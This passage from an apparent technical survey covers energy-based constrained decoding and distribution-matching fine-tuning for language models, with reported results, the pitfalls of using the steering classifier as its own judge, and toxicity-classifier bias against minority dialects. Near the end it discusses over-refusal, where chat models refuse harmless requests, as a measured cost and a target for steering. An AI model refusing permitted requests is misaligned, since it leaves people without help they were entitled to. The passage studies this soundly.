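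Text has no gradient in the ordinary sense, because no word lies halfway between "petrol" and "water". Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, got round this with soft tokens. A soft token is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns it into a mixture such as 60% "petrol" and 40% "water". The language model receives the matching weighted average of its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Each step updates the whole sequence of soft tokens ỹ at once:

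ỹ ← ỹ − η · ∇E(ỹ) + noise

The step size η was 0.1, and the chain ran for 2,000 steps while the noise level fell from 1 to 0.01.

The energy in the COLD method combines several terms. The fluency term is low when the mixture at each position matches the language model's prediction from the soft tokens before it. The future-context term is low when the soft text makes a fixed later passage probable. For instance, it favours filling the gap in "The … has eight legs" with a word for a spider. The n-gram term is lower when the text shares more runs of n words with given keywords or a reference sentence.

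At the end, the program has to turn the soft tokens into real ones. Taking the highest-scoring token at each position can produce clumsy text, because the energy terms can conflict. COLD instead works from left to right and, at each position, picks the token with the highest soft score from the language model's k most probable next tokens. This top-k filter makes the text more fluent, but the final text is no longer the sample that the chain produced.

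In a test of abductive reasoning, models wrote a sentence to connect the beginning and end of a short story. People rated 200 examples on a five-point scale. For overall coherence, COLD scored 2.96, compared with 2.87 for DeLorean, an earlier gradient-based method, and 2.70 for a model that ignored the ending. COLD's lead over DeLorean was only 0.09 points, and agreement among the raters was only fair. In a separate round with 125 examples, the same version of COLD scored 2.83, a difference larger than its lead over DeLorean. COLD's sentences fitted the ending better than DeLorean's (3.06 against 2.83) but the beginning worse (4.00 against 4.23).

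When asked to include given keywords, COLD used 94.5% of them, compared with 91.0% for a specialised search method, but its text was rated less fluent (2.07 out of 3, compared with 2.53). Each sample took about 34 seconds to generate with GPT-2 XL. Current chatbots can do these tasks on request, so COLD matters mainly as the first use of Langevin dynamics to generate text.

### Gradient methods and toxicity

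Soft tokens take a lot of memory because every position needs a score for each token in the vocabulary. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which updates one embedding per position instead. After each step, it moves every embedding to that of the nearest real token. Without this projection, most of the low-energy solutions were garbled text.

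MuCoLa also replaces fixed weights with thresholds. For example, a rule might require a classifier's toxicity probability to stay below 0.01. The strength of the penalty rises while the text breaks the rule and falls towards zero once the text complies, leaving only the base model's term. This saves the developer from choosing weights. But the energy keeps changing as the chain runs, so the usual proof of convergence, which assumes a fixed energy, doesn't apply.

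Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. The probability that at least one continuation was toxic was 0.088, compared with 0.520 for GPT-2 and 0.118 for DExperts, which steers each token with two auxiliary language models. The average toxicity of the worst continuation was about the same, at 0.308 for MuCoLa and 0.302 for DExperts. MuCoLa's perplexity was closer to GPT-2's than DExperts' was, but generation took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation. The length had to be set in advance, and outputs of 50 tokens often ended in repetition.

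Small gradient steps followed by projection can leave a text almost unchanged, because projection tends to return each embedding to the same token. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, instead used the gradient to choose among real tokens. Their method keeps two texts, a response and a guide that begins as a copy of it. The program uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would improve the constraint score, then draws a new token for every position of the guide in parallel. The language model then rewrites the response from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from that of the guide's token at the same position. The two stages alternate, and the program returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

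The table shows their results on 1,000 prompts, again with 20-token continuations. BOLT (2023) also uses gradients to steer left-to-right writing, but its adjustments are continuous.

| Method | Average toxicity of worst continuation | Share of toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.266 | 10.2% | 38.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.269 | 7.6% | 58.0 |
| BOLT | 0.264 | 6.8% | 27.3 |
| Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing | 0.211 | 6.8% | 25.6 |

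The new method lowered worst-case toxicity, produced the same share of toxic texts as BOLT and ran more than twice as fast. All the toxicity figures come from Perspective API, an automatic classifier that makes errors. The method is closer to a search than to a sampler, because its constraint affects the response only indirectly, through the guide, the language model always takes the highest-scoring token, and the program keeps the best result. The experiment does not show that responses appear in proportion to p · exp(−λE).

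### Samplers that converge to the wrong distribution

The proportions matter if a developer wants the smallest change to the base model that satisfies a constraint. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) showed that three earlier samplers don't produce the right proportions, however long they run: COLD, MuCoLa and Structured Voronoi Sampling (SVS), which some of the same researchers had published in 2023.

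COLD samples from a distribution over all possible soft texts, most of which don't correspond to any real text. The energy at a real text doesn't determine how much probability lies in the continuous region around it, so this distribution can be very different from the intended one over real texts. MuCoLa returns to real tokens after each step, but it uses only the slope of the energy there, not its value. Two energy functions can have the same slope at every real text but different values, and MuCoLa would behave identically for both, so it can't sample correctly from both. SVS divides the embedding space into one cell per token and assumes that all cells have the same volume under a bell-shaped distribution, which is unrealistic for an actual language model.

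To measure the errors, Du and colleagues built a toy language model with two tokens, represented by −1 and +1, whose energy depends on whether neighbouring tokens agree. The model is small enough that they could compute both the target distribution and the distribution to which MuCoLa converges. COLD ended up far from the target. MuCoLa came fairly close for some step sizes but matched it exactly for none. SVS was correct on this model because, with two symmetric tokens, the cells really are equal.

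The next test ran the samplers on GPT-2, with GPT-2's own distribution as the target, and compared the energies of their texts with those of 2,000 texts that GPT-2 generated in the ordinary way, one token at a time. MuCoLa's energy fell at first, then levelled off at a value that didn't match that of the ordinary texts.

The usual remedy is to add an accept-or-reject step. Dai and Du point out that Langevin dynamics with a finite step size is biased even for continuous data, and that a Metropolis–Hastings test removes the bias. But the test requires the probability of each proposal. For MuCoLa, this is the probability that a noisy step lands anywhere in the region that projects to a given token. Computing it requires an integral over hundreds of dimensions, which is infeasible.

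Du and colleagues avoided the integral by scoring real tokens directly. Their first sampler, p-NCG, gives each candidate token a higher score if the gradient predicts a drop in energy, and a lower score the further it is from the current token. The distance penalty is necessary because the gradient is accurate only near the current token. The program normalises the scores at each position, draws all positions in parallel, and accepts or rejects the whole proposal. As the text becomes fluent, p-NCG rarely proposes changing more than one token. The program then switches to a second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, which revises one position at a time and never proposes the token already there.

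On GPT-2, both samplers reached the right average energy. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-2 on restaurant reviews and asked for reviews of particular cuisines, such as Italian or Japanese. An outside classifier judged whether each review matched the requested cuisine.

| Method | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without constraint | 12% | 5.1 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 |
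| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 |
| p-NCG, then Gibbs with Langevin | 99% | 5.2 |

The combined sampler nearly always met the constraint and was about as fluent as the unconstrained model, although its reviews used half as many distinct words for their length. The claim that correct samplers also write better text depends on this test, which is weak evidence because it covered only 140 sentences of 20 tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler with the wrong distribution may still happen to write good text. The argument that the older samplers miss their targets doesn't depend on this test.

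They also proved that, for a simple class of energies that includes the toy model, the uncorrected p-NCG gets closer to the target as the step size shrinks but needs exponentially more steps. Small steps are therefore not a practical substitute for the correction.

### Regrowing the ending with a modern model

Since 2025, most of this work has dropped gradients and used the base model itself to make proposals. The program picks a random position in the current answer, keeps everything before it and lets the model write a new ending. In *Sample, Don't Search*, this gives a very simple acceptance rule. The two answers share a beginning, so p(y′)/p(y) is the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one. The proposal ratio contains the same two probabilities the other way up, and they cancel. Only the energies and the lengths |y| and |y′| remain:

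A = min( 1, exp( −λ( E(y′) − E(y) ) ) · |y| / |y′| )

The acceptance probability includes the lengths because a given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer text. Suppose the current answer has 40 tokens and an energy of 1, and the proposed one has 50 tokens and an energy of 3. At λ = 1, the program accepts the proposal with probability exp(−2) × 40/50, or about 0.11. The program doesn't need the base model's probabilities, so the method also works with a model available only as a service, provided the service can continue a text from a given beginning.

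The researchers tested the method, QAlign, on an open model with 8 billion parameters and a general-purpose reward model. With 1,024 answers per question, it averaged 67.1% on five tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, none of which concerned safety. Best-of-n averaged 53.5%, but this comparison overstates the benefit of the sampling, because QAlign takes a vote among the answers in its chain, whereas best-of-n returns a single answer. Among ordinary drafts, a vote weighted by reward scored 59.2% and a plain majority vote scored 62.3%, so the gain from the chain is closer to 5 points than to 14.

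A program can also regrow the ending under a grammar mask and use the acceptance step to correct the distortion that masking causes. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes this combination. For example, masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17 among the binary strings from the previous section. Suppose the program redraws the whole string at each step. It always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls to 0.27 after one step, 0.069 after five and 0.059 after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

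In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote program fragments and parse trees. Compared with masking alone, ten steps reduced the estimated KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 when each step cut the text at a random position, 2.4 when it favoured positions where the model was uncertain, and 5.1 when it discarded the text and started again. Starting again converged fastest, so for texts of this kind, revising had no advantage over reweighting fresh drafts.

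Starting again takes more computation for longer texts, and a fresh draft is less likely to be good throughout. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses random regrowth to sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power α. This is the usual target with E(y) = −log p(y) and λ = α − 1. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) states that regenerating full answers is too slow and that convergence can take exponentially many steps. Following earlier work on power sampling, it runs Metropolis–Hastings on the first block of tokens, then on the first two blocks, and so on, so that each stage starts from a reasonable text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same cut-and-regrow proposal to study outputs that a model rarely produces.

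### Constraints in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are designed to revise text. They start with every position masked and fill in several positions at a time, sometimes masking some again. Ordinary grammar masking assumes that the model writes from left to right, so it doesn't work for them. The model also draws the tokens at each step independently. If it gives "(" and "[" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at one position, and ")" and "]" equal probabilities at the next, half of the pairs won't match.

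*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang, 2026) solves this for any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Because the positions are independent within a step, a program can add up the probability of all valid completions state by state, without listing them. It can then draw all the tokens together from the correct conditional distribution. In the bracket example, it would return "()" 60% of the time and "[]" 40%.

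The method substantially improved accuracy in calling software functions, writing database queries and solving Sudoku on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it needed little extra computation. Dang's sampling is exact within each step, but this doesn't make the finished text an exact sample from the diffusion model conditional on the rule. Each step estimates which completions are likely from the independent predictions, but the model's later predictions will depend on the tokens it has already filled in. *DConstrain* (2026) is a later system for the same kind of model.

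### How to notice a chain that has not mixed

A chain has mixed when its current text no longer depends noticeably on where it started. Convergence proofs guarantee that this happens eventually, but a program may stop before it does. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the target has several separate regions of good texts and the chain stays in one of them. Qin and colleagues suspected this had happened when they used Mix and Match to rewrite story endings, because its output stayed very close to the original ending and fitted the new story poorly.

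The acceptance rate is the easiest check. A rate near zero means the chain is stuck. The QAlign researchers set λ for a rate of about 50%. But a chain can accept many proposals and still barely move. In a 200-token answer, a random cut falls within the first ten tokens 5% of the time, so if the program accepts half of those proposals, the opening changes only about once in 40 steps. Counting how many tokens change at each step, and how many different tokens appear at each position, directly measures how much the chain moves. Pynadath and Zhang did both and found that BOLT made fewer and fewer changes as it ran.

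A plot of the energy over time should level off, but it can level off at the wrong value, as happened with MuCoLa on GPT-2. The only way to tell is to compare it with the energy of exact samples. These are easy to get at λ = 0, where the target is the base model. Comparing at λ = 0 is a useful test for gradient samplers, but it is too easy for chains that regrow endings, because they accept almost every proposal there. A harder test uses the largest λ at which rejection sampling is still practical.

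When exact sampling isn't feasible, a developer can run several chains and see whether they agree, but the starting texts must be very different. With the earlier manipulative prompt, the base model recommends petrol 99.9% of the time, while at λ = 5 petrol makes up less than 0.1% of the target distribution. If ten chains start from the base model's own drafts and each redraws the whole answer ten times, then about nine times out of ten every chain will recommend petrol throughout. The energy will be flat, the chains will agree completely, and the acceptance rate will be 100%. An eleventh chain that starts from the harmless answer would stay at energy 0 while the others stay at 3.

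## Training the constraint into the model

The sampling methods described so far require extra computation for every answer. A developer can instead do most of this computation once, by training the model to imitate the target distribution, and then generate answers in the ordinary way. Many chatbot developers already do something close to this when they use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which has the same target distribution.

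### The target behind reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, a reward model r scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the model from drifting too far from the base model p, developers subtract a penalty. The trained model π then maximises

J(π) = (average reward of texts from π) − β · KL(π‖p)

where β sets the size of the penalty. To find the maximum, let q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ( log q(y) − log p(y) + log Z ). After substituting this for the reward, the terms in log p(y) cancel, which leaves

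J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = q. The optimum is therefore the usual target distribution, with the reward as negative energy and strength λ = 1/β. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Earlier papers gave the optimum without deriving it.

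In the wasp example with β = 1, the base model scores −0.75, a model that always recommends a pest controller scores −0.693, and the hard ban scores −0.598. The target at λ = 1 scores −0.404, which is log Z. Without the penalty, the hard ban and the model that always recommends a pest controller would tie for the highest score, so nothing in the objective would preserve the advice to wait until winter.

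The value of β says little about how often the trained model will comply. For a pass-or-fail rule, the target multiplies the odds of a pass by exp(λ). If a share A of the base model's answers pass, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that reaching a pass rate of μ takes

λ = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A )

A 90% pass rate requires a λ of 2.2 if half of the base model's answers pass and 4.4 if a tenth do. A single β therefore gives uneven protection across prompts, as a single λ did on the manipulative prompt about the wasps' nest.

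### Distributional policy gradient

Policy gradient is the standard way to train on a reward. It samples a text from the model and adjusts the parameters to raise that text's log-probability, with a step proportional to the reward. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) adapted this method to fit a whole distribution.

Their method, distributional policy gradient (DPG), minimises KL(q‖π). If the program could draw texts from the target q, it would simply train the model on them. Since it usually can't, it draws texts from π and corrects for the switch by giving each one the weight

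w(y) = p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / π(y)

This weight is q(y)/π(y) multiplied by Z, which is constant and so only changes the step size. In the wasp example, π starts as the base model, so the first weights are 1, 0.37, 0.05 and 1. Korbak and colleagues later subtracted Z from every weight to make training more stable. The pest controller and waiting answers then get +0.33, the insecticide answer −0.30 and the petrol answer −0.62. Once π matches the target, every weight equals Z, so the differences are all zero and training stops.

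In initial experiments, training had difficulty converging when the texts came from the model being trained, which kept changing. Parshakova and colleagues therefore drew them from a frozen copy, which they replaced only when the trained model did better on held-out data. They tested this on 30-digit binary strings that all contained a fixed pattern. An ordinary model trained on 500 strings rarely reproduced the pattern. Adding an energy based on whether a string contained the pattern, then fitting a new model with DPG, made the pattern about 280 times as common on average. The results were close to those of training on exact samples from the target, which could be drawn only because the task was so simple. With 20,000 training strings, the ordinary model had already learned the pattern and DPG added almost nothing.

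### Requiring a rate as well as a rule

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used DPG to impose requirements on a model's output as a whole, such as that half of its biographies be about women. Their base model, a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, produced biographies of women only 7.4% of the time.

Let φ(y) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and set E(y) = −φ(y). Dymetman's formula gives λ = log(0.926/0.074), or about 2.53, for a target of 50% women. This multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by 12.5. Among 1,000 drafts, the 74 about women would then have a total weight of about 926, equal to that of the other 926 drafts.

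With several requirements, each feature φᵢ has its own λᵢ, and no simple formula gives their values. Khalifa and colleagues found them numerically:

1. Draw a large batch of texts from the base model.
2. For trial values of the λᵢ, give each text the weight exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …).
3. Compute the weighted share of texts that have each feature.
4. Adjust the λᵢ by gradient descent until the shares are close to the required rates.

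The same batch can be used to test every trial value of λᵢ. A negative λᵢ makes a feature rarer, and an infinite one imposes a rule on every text. Once the λᵢ were fixed, the model was trained with DPG, and it replaced the frozen copy whenever its estimated divergence from the target was smaller than the copy's.

The table shows the results for four sets of requirements.

| Requirements | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
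|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four rates at once | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Only sportspeople, half of them women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
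| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |

Every rate moved toward its target, but science reached only half of its 40% goal, and a quarter of the biographies that should have been about scientists were not. Part of the shortfall may come from the λᵢ, because the search for them stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a single rate to be off by ten percentage points. The rest comes from training. Eikema and colleagues nearly closed a similar gap by adding quasi-rejection sampling, which takes up to a thousand drafts per answer.

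Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments in which every text had to follow a rule, such as including a certain word or being classified as positive. DPG stayed closest to the target and produced the most varied text, although its average compliance was still below 100% when training ended. In one experiment, they drew 10,000 samples from each model trained to write very positive text. A model trained to maximise p(y) · exp(−E(y)) wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" all 10,000 times. A model trained on a reward with a KL penalty wrote the same sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times.

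### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this kind of repetition, and the target distribution is varied. But reward training minimises KL(π‖q), whereas DPG minimises KL(q‖π). Both divergences are zero when π matches the target q exactly, and they lead to different errors when it can't.

Suppose the target q assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two safe answers and 0 to a third, banned answer. A model π that always writes the first safe answer has a KL(π‖q) of 0.69 and an infinite KL(q‖π), because it never writes the second. A model that writes each safe answer 40% of the time and the banned one 20% of the time has an infinite KL(π‖q) and a KL(q‖π) of only 0.22. The repetitive model therefore scores better under reward training, which minimizes KL(π‖q), while DPG minimizes KL(q‖π) and so leads to the more varied model even though it sometimes writes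 the banned answer.

Dymetman shows the same trade-off in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Each text is a string of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and is valid if its first and last tokens match. In the trained model, each token's probability depends only on the token before it, so the model can't represent the rule properly. Reward training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at λ = 5, and 97% on 000 alone at λ = 10. Minimising KL(q‖π) instead keeps much more variety, but only 39% of the strings are valid, barely more than the base model's 35%.

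In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues used a setting, α, to move training gradually between the two directions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, where a proof either passes or fails. Training close to the KL(π‖q) end gave the best chance of a correct proof on the first attempt, while training nearer the other end solved the most problems within 256 attempts. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did much better than the base model on one attempt, but the base model caught up by 16 attempts. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because GRPO ran without a KL penalty. With a strong penalty, GRPO lost much less variety.

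Reversing the penalty that ties the model to its starting point changes the target itself. Two other studies tried this for reasoning, with mixed results. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with the usual penalty kept only about 85% of their earlier successes on problems outside the training domain, and reversing the penalty gave better results. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual direction worked better for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

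For a safety rule, a repetitive model is usually less harmful than one that breaks the rule, which favours KL(π‖q) if nothing checks the trained model's answers. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence, which matters little in theorem proving, could be a concern when developers train models to follow policies. If a program checks the answers afterwards, variety matters more, because the program can remove violations but can't supply answers the model doesn't produce.

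### Adding a final check

Training alone can't guarantee compliance with a hard rule, because the softmax gives every text a nonzero probability. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) also proves that, unless P = NP, there are base models and easily checked rules for which no efficient next-token model matches the target distribution. In the proof, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts only correct solutions. A next-token model that matched the target could be used to determine whether any given puzzle has a solution, which is a hard problem.

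Their method, GUARD, trains a model π towards the target and then draws answers from it until one passes the rule. Let A be the share that pass and π′ the distribution of the answers returned. The check divides the probability of every passing answer by A, so

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π′) + log(1/A)

The first term on the right measures how distorted the returned answers are, and the second grows with the number of drafts needed. Neither can exceed KL(q‖π), the divergence on the left, so reducing it, as DPG does, limits both.

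In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text. The base model did so once in 435 drafts, but after training with DPG, 41.6% of drafts passed. In another, GPT-2 had to give a very happy ending to a story with a sad opening, and training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Kim and colleagues started DPG from a model with the rule in its prompt, because the base model produced too few passing drafts to learn from.

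The prompt alone, without training, also raised the pass rate, but it distorted the answers. In the first experiment, a score for shared five-word sequences was 0.032 for exact samples from the target, 0.040 for GUARD with DPG and 0.156 for GUARD with only the prompt. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning of its answers.

The guarantee covers only the rule as the program checks it, and Kim and colleagues note that a faulty check would still let bad answers through. The check also doesn't correct the trained model's preferences among the answers that pass, whereas quasi-rejection sampling would.

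### Tuned models as energy-based models

Since 2025, several researchers have used the formula for the optimum to analyse tuned models. Blondel and colleagues describe reward training as distilling an energy-based model into a next-token model, and their error bound applies to this step.

In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, Tan and Hong (2025) study a tuned model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They assume that the reward for a revision is the difference in quality between the two answers, and that the base model's revisions have a certain symmetry. Under these assumptions, the revisions satisfy detailed balance, as Metropolis–Hastings moves do, and the answers approach a stable distribution. That distribution favours both good answers and answers that were common in the training data, so it need not favour safe answers. The proof also assumes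 that training reached the exact optimum, but Kim and colleagues show that this optimum can be out of reach.

*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match average features, as in Khalifa and colleagues' work, but here the features are internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, and the target averages come from real texts. Training rewards each generated continuation for resembling the real one and penalizes it for resembling the other generated ones. The accompanying paper, *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), shows that with a KL penalty the optimum is again the base model multiplied by an exponential factor. On programming tasks, the method matched reinforcement learning on test results without running any tests during training, and it also predicted real text better. It could suit requirements that are easier to show by example than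 to write down, but the experiments covered only code and translation.

### Choosing between training and sampling

Training is most useful when many requests share the same constraint. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, training used about 800,000 drafts and reduced the number needed per answer from 435 to 2.4. At that rate, the drafts saved would equal those used in training after about 1,850 answers, not counting the computation for updating the model. If the base model already complies half the time, rejection sampling needs two drafts per answer, so training saves little.

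Changing the rule or λ usually requires retraining, whereas a sampler can use a different λ for each request. Sampling can also work with models whose parameters the developer can't change. For example, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) samples from AI agents available only as a service, aiming for the same optimum as reward training.

Sampling is also more exact, but only if the sampler has enough computation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that remains exact but discards fewer drafts as it runs. The sampler records every opening that can't lead to a valid answer and removes that opening's probability from later draws. This helps when a program can check the rule on unfinished text, but under a rule about advice it would, like masking, exclude almost nothing.

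When a trained model gives bad answers, the energy function may be wrong or the training may have fallen short of the target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for keeping these two failures separate in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. On prompts where rejection sampling is feasible, a developer can tell them apart by drawing exact samples from the target. If those samples are bad too, more training towards the same target won't help.

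## Testing whether an energy function captures a safety rule

Even a perfect sample from the target distribution can be dangerous if the energy function gives dangerous answers a low energy. In the wasp example, an energy of 0 for the insecticide answer would raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.35 at λ = 1, and the sampler would still pass every check. To show that an energy function makes a model safer, researchers therefore have to establish whether the sampler reaches the energies it should, whether low-energy answers follow the rule, and how much helpfulness and fluency the model loses. Papers often treat these as one question, for example by reporting a fall in a classifier's score as a fall in harm.

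| Question | Measurement that answers it | Measurement that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sampler reach the right energies? | Energies of its outputs, compared with those of exact samples | A flat energy curve |
| Do low-energy answers keep the rule? | Violations among the constrained model's outputs, as people or an independent judge label them | The score that did the steering |
| What does the model lose? | False refusals, helpfulness of safe answers and accuracy on ordinary tasks, by topic and group | Average perplexity |

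The labels have to come from the constrained model's own outputs, because steering changes which answers appear. A scorer that is accurate on the base model's answers may be wrong about many of the answers that steering makes common.

### Why the judge must differ from the scorer

Suppose 10% of the base model's answers break a rule. A classifier flags 90% of the violations and, by mistake, 5% of the acceptable answers, and a program discards every flagged answer. Out of 1,000 drafts, 10 violations and 855 acceptable answers remain, so the true violation rate is 1.2%. If the same classifier is used to evaluate the remaining answers, the measured rate will be zero, no matter how many violations the classifier missed.

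A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag 9 of the remaining violations and about 43 acceptable answers, for a reported rate of 6.0%. This is too high, but a developer who knows the error rates can correct it by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

(0.0598 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.012

Two classifiers are rarely independent. If they were trained on the same labels, they may miss the same violations, and the one used as the judge will also undercount them. The judge therefore needs different training labels and a different network, and people need to check a sample of its verdicts. Even for a property as simple as sentiment, Mix and Match's success rate was far lower when measured by an outside classifier than by its own.

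As violations become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's flags. In this example, a third of the second classifier's flags are false alarms before filtering and 83% after.

### What happened with toxicity scores

Researchers trying to make language models less toxic ran into this problem in 2021. Most of them measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more abusive.

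*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared toxicity scores from Perspective, a tool developed by Jigsaw, with human ratings. The study reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in several ways, including removing high-scoring documents from the training data and filtering the output. The output filter sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a classifier labeled safe. This classifier was a separate network from Perspective, but it was trained on comments released by Jigsaw.

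For harmless prompts, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 5% with the output filter, and to 1% when the researchers also used the strictest filter on the training data. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 31% with the output filter, and to 8% with both filters.

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their ratings confirmed that toxicity had fallen, and on average they moved in the same direction as Perspective's automatic scores. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. With the strictest training filter alone, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore have removed harmless mentions of gay people without making the model less toxic. The human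 ratings were also noisy, with agreement between raters of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the effect on minority groups more directly by detoxifying GPT-2 and computing its perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, a method that follows a classifier's gradient, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Part of the increase probably occurred because the methods had learned from online comments rather than tweets.

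Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on White-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With GeDi, which steers GPT-2 with a second language model, the ratio rose to almost 400 at high strength. The strength setting multiplies the whole score, so raising it amplifies the scorer's biases along with its correct scores.

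Crowdworkers saw similar damage in text generated by the detoxified models, which was less toxic than GPT-2's but more likely to change the subject, especially after prompts in African-American English. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as signs of abuse.

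A biased judge can also find differences that people don't see. Welbl and colleagues gave their model the beginnings of tweets in both dialects. Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the White-aligned ones. After strict filtering of the training data, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters found little difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after. These averages came from only 100 samples per setting, so a small gap could still exist.

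Average perplexity can hide damage to a group. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on a text of n tokens by at most log(1/ε)/n per token. Suppose a filter rejects each text about actresses with probability 99% and accepts everything else. Those texts become up to 100 times rarer, but the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 per token. The unfiltered model's loss on sentences about actresses was 3.41, so the change would be easy to miss.

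The judge can also change. Perspective's developers retrain it frequently, and Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that a newer version ranked the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, in a different order. They warned that studies relying on older scores may have reached wrong conclusions. Welbl and colleagues copied their GPT-2 results from an earlier paper, so their reported 17-fold improvement over the best previous method is less reliable than the fall from 44% to 1%, for which they scored both models themselves.

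Toxicity is only one kind of harm, and polite advice can still be dangerous. More recent studies mostly test whether chat models comply with dangerous requests. Because these models already refuse many requests, the studies also need to count false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests.

### Energy Landscape Steering

*Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used an energy function to reduce false refusals without making the model more likely to help with harmful requests. The method, Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), scores the model's hidden states instead of its text. A hidden state, h, is the vector that one layer computes at each token.

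To train the energy, they took 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful medical prompts, had the language model respond to them, and stored the hidden states. A state counted as good if it came from an answer to a harmless prompt or a refusal of a harmful one. It counted as bad if it came from a false refusal or from compliance with a harmful request. For each layer, a small network then learned an energy by minimising a contrastive loss:

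L = −log( exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(−E(h⁻)/τ) ) )

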